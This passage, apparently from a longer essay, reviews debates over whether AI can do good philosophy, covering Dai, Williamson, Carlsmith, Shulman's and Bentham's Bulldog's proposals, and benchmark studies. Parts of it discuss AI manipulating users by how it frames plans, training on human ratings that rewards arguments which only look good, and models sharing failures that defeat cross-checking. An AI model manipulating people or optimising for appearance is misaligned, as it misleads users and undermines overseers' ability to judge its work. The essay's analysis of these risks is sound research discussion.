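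A developer could use B alone, training a model to evaluate arguments and then having a computer search for the ones that score best. Dai thought this might work out well, but he was not confident that leaving out A and C would be safe, especially in the long run. He thought machine learning would struggle with A because there are too few examples, and with C because nobody can observe the hidden state.

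These reasons look weaker given how developers train language models today. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including much of published philosophy. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. The model therefore doesn't need a record of every idea philosophers considered and dropped, because it can propose thousands of arguments and learn from their scores. This makes A much easier, but only if the scores are good.

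In mathematics the score can come from a proof checker, which is unaffected by how well an argument is written. Philosophical arguments have to be scored by people, or by models trained to judge as people do, so a search for arguments that score well will also find bad ones that these judges overrate. Dai mentioned this danger in passing, as a reason for safety precautions. With current training methods it is the main difficulty, and it concerns B, the part he thought a developer might approximate most easily.

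Part C has changed too. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text affects what they propose next and how they judge it. Within a single task, the text serves some of the functions of Dai's hidden state. A model may also infer a good deal about the human hidden state, because a person's state of mind affects what they write, and training rewards learning anything that helps predict the next sentence.

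Dai's other objection to imitation still applies after these changes. Two thinkers can agree on every argument so far and still come to different conclusions after another thousand years of thought. More text will rule out some possible differences between a model and the people it learned from, but no finite amount will rule them all out. Similarly, someone observing the halting machine can't confirm that it never halts, however long they watch.

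In 2023, someone wondered whether language models that were competent at so many tasks would really be worse at philosophy. Dai wasn't sure, but he thought it very risky to rely on their being good at it by default. A model might learn good philosophy from its text and then lose it when developers train it on human ratings, which reward arguments that look good. It might keep the ability, but users would not know which philosophers to ask it to emulate. Or developers might discover the weakness only after building the system, when investors would not want to hear that it should not be released.

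Another of Dai's acquaintances had an idea for making AI philosophically competent and was pretty sure it would work, but was too busy to write it up.

### Would agreement between models be enough?

If we can't check one model, we might compare several. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building a series of better and better models of philosophy and testing them against each other and against human reasoning held out of their training data. If the models went on agreeing as they improved, we could choose actions that most of them rated as good. Models would count as agreeing if each rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed. The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early on, but called the optimism "not well justified and possibly motivated".

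Dai replied that the models could easily share an error nobody had thought to test for. They might all fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and we would not know because we had not yet realised that such problems exist. He thought the proposal could work but was much riskier than protecting a group of human thinkers or reaching a real understanding of philosophy.

Using several models helps much less if they tend to fail together. Suppose there are five, and each misses a disastrous answer one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. If the failures all come from the same flaw, all five will miss it one time in ten, and the other four models add nothing. Current models learn from much of the same public text and from similar human ratings, so some of their failures will probably coincide. Comparing models is still worthwhile,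 since a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

### Is philosophy just another science?

Everything so far assumes that philosophy is unlike other subjects. Timothy Williamson, who was Oxford's Wykeham Professor of Logic until 2023, thinks it is much more ordinary. An April 2026 LessWrong post, *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, sets out his position and applies it to AI. On this view, philosophy is a science but, like mathematics and computer science, not a natural one. It differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophy progresses through small contributions from thousands of researchers, most of whom are not geniuses.

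If so, an AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy. Developers could speed up the work by running many copies of the AI on small parts of a problem. The post's author still thought Dai was more likely to be right than Williamson, but was not confident and wanted the opposing view to circulate.

Williamson's own work suggests another reason for optimism. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2025) treats metaphilosophy as a part of philosophy and holds that people can do philosophy without having the concept of it. An AI might then do good philosophy before anyone had solved metaphilosophy. Dai can accept this and still ask, as he asked Shah, how we would know whether the AI was doing it well.

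In the leading reply to the post, the commenter, apparently Dai, argued that science and mathematics have formal theories and philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Science has Solomonoff induction, which means predicting by Bayesian updating from the universal prior, and mathematics has logic and set theory. The commenter granted that these theories are far from perfect, but took them as signs that people understand science and mathematics better than philosophy, and said this understanding also helps people make faster progress and build more competent AI.

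This overstates what the formal theories do for science. Physicists made great progress for centuries before anyone proposed Solomonoff induction, and they don't use it now, since no computer can carry it out exactly. They relied on experiments, which gave them the kind of ground truth Dai could not find in philosophy. Even if Williamson is right that philosophers reason much as other scientists do, an AI might still learn philosophy more slowly without such checks. Running thousands of copies of the AI helps only if someone can tell which of their results to keep.

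A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* was optimistic about AI doing philosophy because they saw philosophy as the analysis of concepts, a view Williamson would reject. For example, to find out whether ravens must be black, we can imagine a bird that is just like a raven except for its dark grey feathers. Most of us would still call it a raven, so blackness is not part of the concept. The commenter compared such judgments to a scientist's observations and expected any sufficiently general AI to be good at making them, because it would benefit from having clear concepts. They thought the danger would come from a powerful but narrow system with part of its reasoning fixed in advance, such as a rule that it must always use Bayesian updating.

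Dai asked what an AI should do when people's intuitions conflict, as they do over Newcomb's problem, or when nearly everyone's intuitions are wrong. The commenter replied that most such conflicts arise because the question is unclear. Taking both boxes may be the most useful decision once you face the boxes, while taking one may follow from the most useful general decision rule. That may well explain the disagreement, but an AI in that situation still has to choose.

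### If no way of doing philosophy is correct

Connor Leahy found it plausible that no metaphilosophy is correct, just as he thought no preferences are, and that people make things up based on their starting assumptions and surroundings. Dai said this was "definitely a possibility", which he had considered himself, and wished more people would study it. Leahy also distrusted long chains of abstract reasoning. He expected to learn more philosophy from running a company, as he was doing at the time, than from thinking hard in isolation. Dai could not see which philosophical questions running a company would clarify.

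Another commenter thought this view made metaphilosophy more important. The commenter argued that if there is a correct way to do philosophy, a sufficiently capable AI may find it without us, but otherwise people must decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the work to agents smarter than themselves. The commenter did not think mainstream alignment research was dealing with this problem. Leahy thought the position reasonable and said the best response was to gain time by slowing AI development.

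A further comment made the worry more specific. Many alignment researchers already believe a powerful AI could have almost any final goal, so developers have to give it the right one. The same may be true of its prior and decision theory. What we call good philosophy would then depend partly on choices that an AI, however intelligent, has no reason to make as we would.

Someone else thought ordinary alignment would cover all this. If a user asks an AI to do what is ethically good, and the AI follows its own poor philosophy instead, it has failed to do what the user intended. A competent AI would know that its philosophy was weak, try to improve it, and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. This is a good answer if the user's request has a definite meaning that the AI can discover. But if several interpretations of "good" are equally faithful to what the user meant, the AI will still have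 to pick one, however long it studies the request.

One reader was content to let the developers choose the AI's style of philosophy. He thought Dai might be treating a choice between incompatible ways of reasoning as if it were uncertainty about a fact. Most of the prominent alignment researchers in his community already did philosophy in a style he approved of, which avoids talk of objective right and wrong. If they labelled the training data and the rest of alignment went well, he expected to be satisfied with the AI's philosophy, though a philosopher who believes in objective right and wrong would have less reason to be.

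## Will ordinary training make AI good at philosophy, and how could we tell?

Whatever style of philosophy developers choose, they have to train an AI to do it well. In January 2024, Dai explained in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* why he doubts that ordinary training will achieve this. The post compares philosophy with a well-known weakness of image generators at the time, which could produce an impressive landscape but often drew hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs.

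### Hands and philosophy

Dai collected explanations for the bad hands and asked which of them also applied to philosophy:

| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Is good training data scarce? | Yes | Yes |
| Is much of the existing data unhelpful? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a small share of all training data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can people quickly make more good data? | Yes | No |
| Do we have an explicit theory of it? | Yes | No |
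| Can people easily check the results? | Yes | No |

An image model needs many good examples to learn to draw hands, because a hand can take many poses and a photograph shows little of it. But most hands in the training images are tiny, and they make up so little of the data that the model gains little by getting them right. Similarly, good philosophical writing is scarce, a lot of text labelled "philosophy" is no help, and philosophy is a small part of a language model's training data.

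However, developers who need more pictures of hands can take them. They also know how hands are built, and one program repaired badly generated hands by using the fact that a hand is a compact solid object. And anyone can spot an error such as a sixth finger. Dai therefore thought that hands were "ultimately not a very hard problem", but he saw none of these advantages in philosophy.

In a later comment he noted that AI-generated hands had become a lot better. We would expect this from the analogy, so it is no reason to expect the same improvement in philosophy. It doesn't confirm Dai's pessimism either, because that depends on the three rows where hands and philosophy differ. He added that leading models still could not count fingers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all counted ten in a picture that contained eight, and ChatGPT 4o counted twelve. Those models date from early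 2025 or before, but the example suggests that the ability to make something look right can develop separately from the ability to check it.

One commenter suspected that the landscapes were as bad as the hands, but that people notice mistakes in hands more easily. Dai replied that any human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. If the commenter was right, the lesson for philosophy is worse than the one Dai drew, because most readers may judge a philosophical essay by its general appearance, as they do a landscape.

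Another commenter asked whether good examples of philosophy exist but are hard to find, or whether nobody can reliably tell which examples are good. Dai gave some probability to each. Developers could solve the first problem by paying experts to search for good examples, but this would not help with the second.

### Would people notice bad philosophy?

The main objection in the thread came from a commenter who asked why AI would not become good at philosophy by default. A model could learn from the existing literature, and people could rate its answers, perhaps after watching AIs debate each other. If this failed, people would notice and would not knowingly hand power to incompetent AIs, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The commenter granted that good philosophy may be hard to recognise, but argued that training on human ratings rewards whatever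 looks good in any field, including economic policy, and so preferred to work on that general problem.

Dai answered that we can probably recover from bad economic policies, but that we might not recover if people used AI to make their present values permanent, perhaps to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology. He also repeated his worry that persuasive AIs would manipulate people with bad arguments. He replied to many of the commenter's other questions that he was "pretty uncertain", which he thought left plenty of room for risk.

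In another exchange about the post, Dai explained why people might not notice. Almost nobody trusted the AIs of the time to do philosophy, because they were so bad at it. If their philosophy improved more in appearance than in substance, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to talk those people out of it.

The comparison with mathematicians is weak for the same reason, since an employer can have a proof checked. The commenter's point about the general problem is stronger, because a method that stopped models from producing work that merely looks good would help with philosophy too. But researchers can most easily test such a method on questions with known answers, and they would then have to hope that it also works on questions without them.

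### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) divides the problem in two. An AI must be able to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, and it must be disposed to do it. He expects the capability to arrive eventually by default, since a superintelligent AI will know how people would extend their ethics to a new case. His main worry is that the AI may know this and still reason differently. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

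He calls this philosophy "human-like" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, our moral practices may not settle whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and people could extend those practices in several ways. We may still care that an AI extends them the way we would. Teaching it to do so may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching them mathematics.

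Carlsmith's most urgent case is manipulation. Suppose an AI can predict that its user will agree to a plan if it describes the plan one way and refuse if it describes the plan another way. The AI's choice of description then determines the user's answer. Asking the user which description to use doesn't avoid this, because the AI can predict the response to that question too. The AI needs to understand well where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and Carlsmith thinks people themselves understand this poorly.

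Carlsmith does not think we must answer the great philosophical questions before building such AIs, or "meta-solve" them by becoming confident of a procedure that would answer them. People have always had to decide what to do next without knowing everything that will follow. Some of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or escaping from its developers, are obviously wrong without any sophisticated philosophy, and most philosophical mistakes are survivable. He would therefore first build AIs that follow instructions and don't seize power, and then use them to work on the harder questions.

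Manipulation is an exception to this plan because the AIs helping with the research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. The exception is large because manipulation makes up much of what Dai means by value corruption.

To make AIs better at philosophy, Carlsmith would train them on excellent examples, especially of people applying a principle to a new situation they actually face, and have the best human philosophers evaluate the results. Developers would then use scalable oversight, which is a set of methods for judging AI work that humans can't judge unaided. They would also run experiments on how an AI's views change as it reflects, inspect its internal reasoning, and get help from other AIs with all of this. Carlsmith concedes that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Forecasters can practise on short-range questions and find out whether they were right, but moral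 philosophers never get such feedback.

Dai welcomed the essay but raised five objections in the comments:

1. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and philosophy lacks a trustworthy ground truth. If AIs surpass people at most things but lag behind in philosophy, it may be too late to stop.
2. Human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman AI is optimising for them.
3. The published results of scalable oversight are underwhelming so far, and philosophy seems to pose special difficulties for it.
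4. An AI may seem philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.
5. People disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers must either impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable.

The first four objections are about whether Carlsmith's methods will work, and experiments could provide evidence on at least some of them. The fifth would remain even if his methods worked perfectly. Carlsmith's essay compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow to that of whose wishes it should follow, and leaves both open.

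Dai later saw a "narrow path" to a pause in the situation his first objection describes. The AIs might realise that they were bad at philosophy and understand the strategic implications. He thought they would probably lack this ability by default too, but that developers might find this somewhat easier to fix than philosophical incompetence. This seems plausible, since an AI could, for instance, notice that its moral judgments change with the wording of a question without knowing which of them are right. A pause would still require people to heed the AIs' warning.

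### Two plans for surpassing human philosophers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, made a more optimistic case in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). He argues that people know many things nobody can verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. Evolution gave us the ability to know such things without selecting for philosophy, and developers can aim at philosophical competence more directly. He thinks this competence may come by default with general intelligence, but he does not rely on that and describes two plans.

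In the first plan, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions, and developers train the AIs until they are somewhat better at philosophy than their graders. These AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. For example, a reader can see that Parfit's work is excellent without being able to match it.

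One reader of the Forethought newsletter did not find this assumption at all obvious, and it has to hold on every rung. If each rung independently had a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that the first ten all worked would be only about 35 per cent. Mistakes could also accumulate, because if graders gave high marks to a certain kind of bad argument, the AIs they graded would learn to do the same when grading their successors.

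Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and trusting them where they converge. They might never converge, since an ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. They might also converge on a shared mistake, as in Dai's objection to comparing models.

The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the second plan. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or basic approaches to reasoning. One might give intuitions a lot of weight, and another might strongly prefer simple theories. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones philosophical questions.

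This avoids having to grade philosophy, but the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about questions we can't check. Two AIs that differ only in how far they trust moral intuitions could score the same in mathematics and physics but disagree about ethics. When a reader raised this objection, Bentham's Bulldog proposed adding philosophical questions whose answers we are confident about. The reader replied that we would need a metaphilosophical method to decide which answers to count as right.

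Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that people could, in principle, create an AI able to find the correct answers to major moral questions. This estimate doesn't cover whether ordinary training will produce such an AI, or when. The blogger is more confident that AIs will come closer to the right answers than humans do.

### How good are current models?

We have no good measure of philosophical competence, and philosophers disagree about what one should measure. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) argues that philosophy is more like literature than science and will never produce a "pile of truths". On this view, an AI that lacks human feelings and perceptions cannot do the work for us. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, places current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. This is one person's impression,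 and the available tests measure something narrower than philosophical competence.

The test closest to Dai's concern is about judging arguments. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated each critique, and models then tried to match the ratings. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

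1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts scored the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

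Newer models generally did better. The main measure was how often a model misordered two critiques of the same position, with larger mistakes counting more. Random guessing scored 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-5 0.080. This supports the view that philosophical judgment improves with general ability. But extra reasoning before answering, which developers train mainly on mathematics and programming, made little difference and sometimes hurt. Cooper and colleagues suspect that such training does not carry over to questions without checkable answers, which would be a problem for Shulman's plan.

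The results are limited because the newest model tested dates from August 2025 and the ranking relies on one person's ratings. A model could also do well by recognising the style of AI writing, because the critiques written by AI were disproportionately weak.

*ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 tests of argument skills, also found that the hardest of five skills for language models was judging the quality of arguments, the skill the ladder depends on.

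Models do better at recognising other people's philosophical views. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models and three legally trained annotators to classify 220 US Supreme Court opinions on fourteen questions, such as whether an opinion leans towards natural law. The annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time, and the best models agreed with them about as often. Models then predicted a judge's decision from a profile of the judge's legal philosophy, without the judge's name. They averaged 62 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent they would get by ignoring the profile. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), models role-playing as philosophers of science closely reproduced the average opinions of real ones. Neither study tests whether a model can tell which views are right.

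Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, compared AI with professional philosophers directly. Each year from 2023 to 2025, eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a current OpenAI model answered all the questions. A group that began with 16 philosophy scholars and students rated the answers out of 5 without knowing who had written them:

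| Year | Model | AI | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In interviews, however, the raters became more convinced that AI was incapable of real philosophical thought. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports the study's published conclusion that the raters narrowed their idea of genuine philosophy as they came to recognise the AI's formal skill. They may have unfairly changed their standard so that the AI would not meet it. Or they may have scored for polish, and described in the interviews a real weakness that their scores missed. The study can't show which explanation is right. It was also small, and many of the raters were students.

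Publication is not a clear test either. AI-written prose can evidently satisfy referees, but its acceptance doesn't show how much of the thinking was the AI's. *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude, but Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. Noichl (2026) ran a detector on a sample of nearly 12,000 papers from 2021 to 2026 and reports the result for 2026 in the title, *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*.

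A better test may come from the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which offers $11,000 in prizes for essays generated mainly by AI. Entrants may give the AI some guidance and must explain their methods. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) warns that the judges lean towards technical areas of philosophy, where language models might do better. The organisers expect to announce results at the end of January 2027.

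### The contrast with mathematics

Progress is much easier to measure in mathematics than in philosophy. In December 2026 a LessWrong writer, djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Nobody could make a similar count for philosophy, because philosophers rarely agree that a problem has been resolved.

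In a reply to Kaufman, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero described AI mathematics as largely a matter of trying standard techniques relentlessly until one works. He expected AI to excel at a similar process in philosophy, testing a claim against one objection after another and then looking for a better version. But philosophy has no proof checker, so somebody has to decide which objections succeed, and Claude Opus 4 made its mistake about Aunt Dahlia at that step.

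Some philosophers are trying to use proof checkers in philosophy. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. Pensatura uses AI to develop arguments and examine objections, and it keeps a record of the premises. It also runs the proof checker Lean on arguments it has put into formal language. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that they mean what their author claims. It would accept the argument about Aunt Dahlia because that argument is logically valid.
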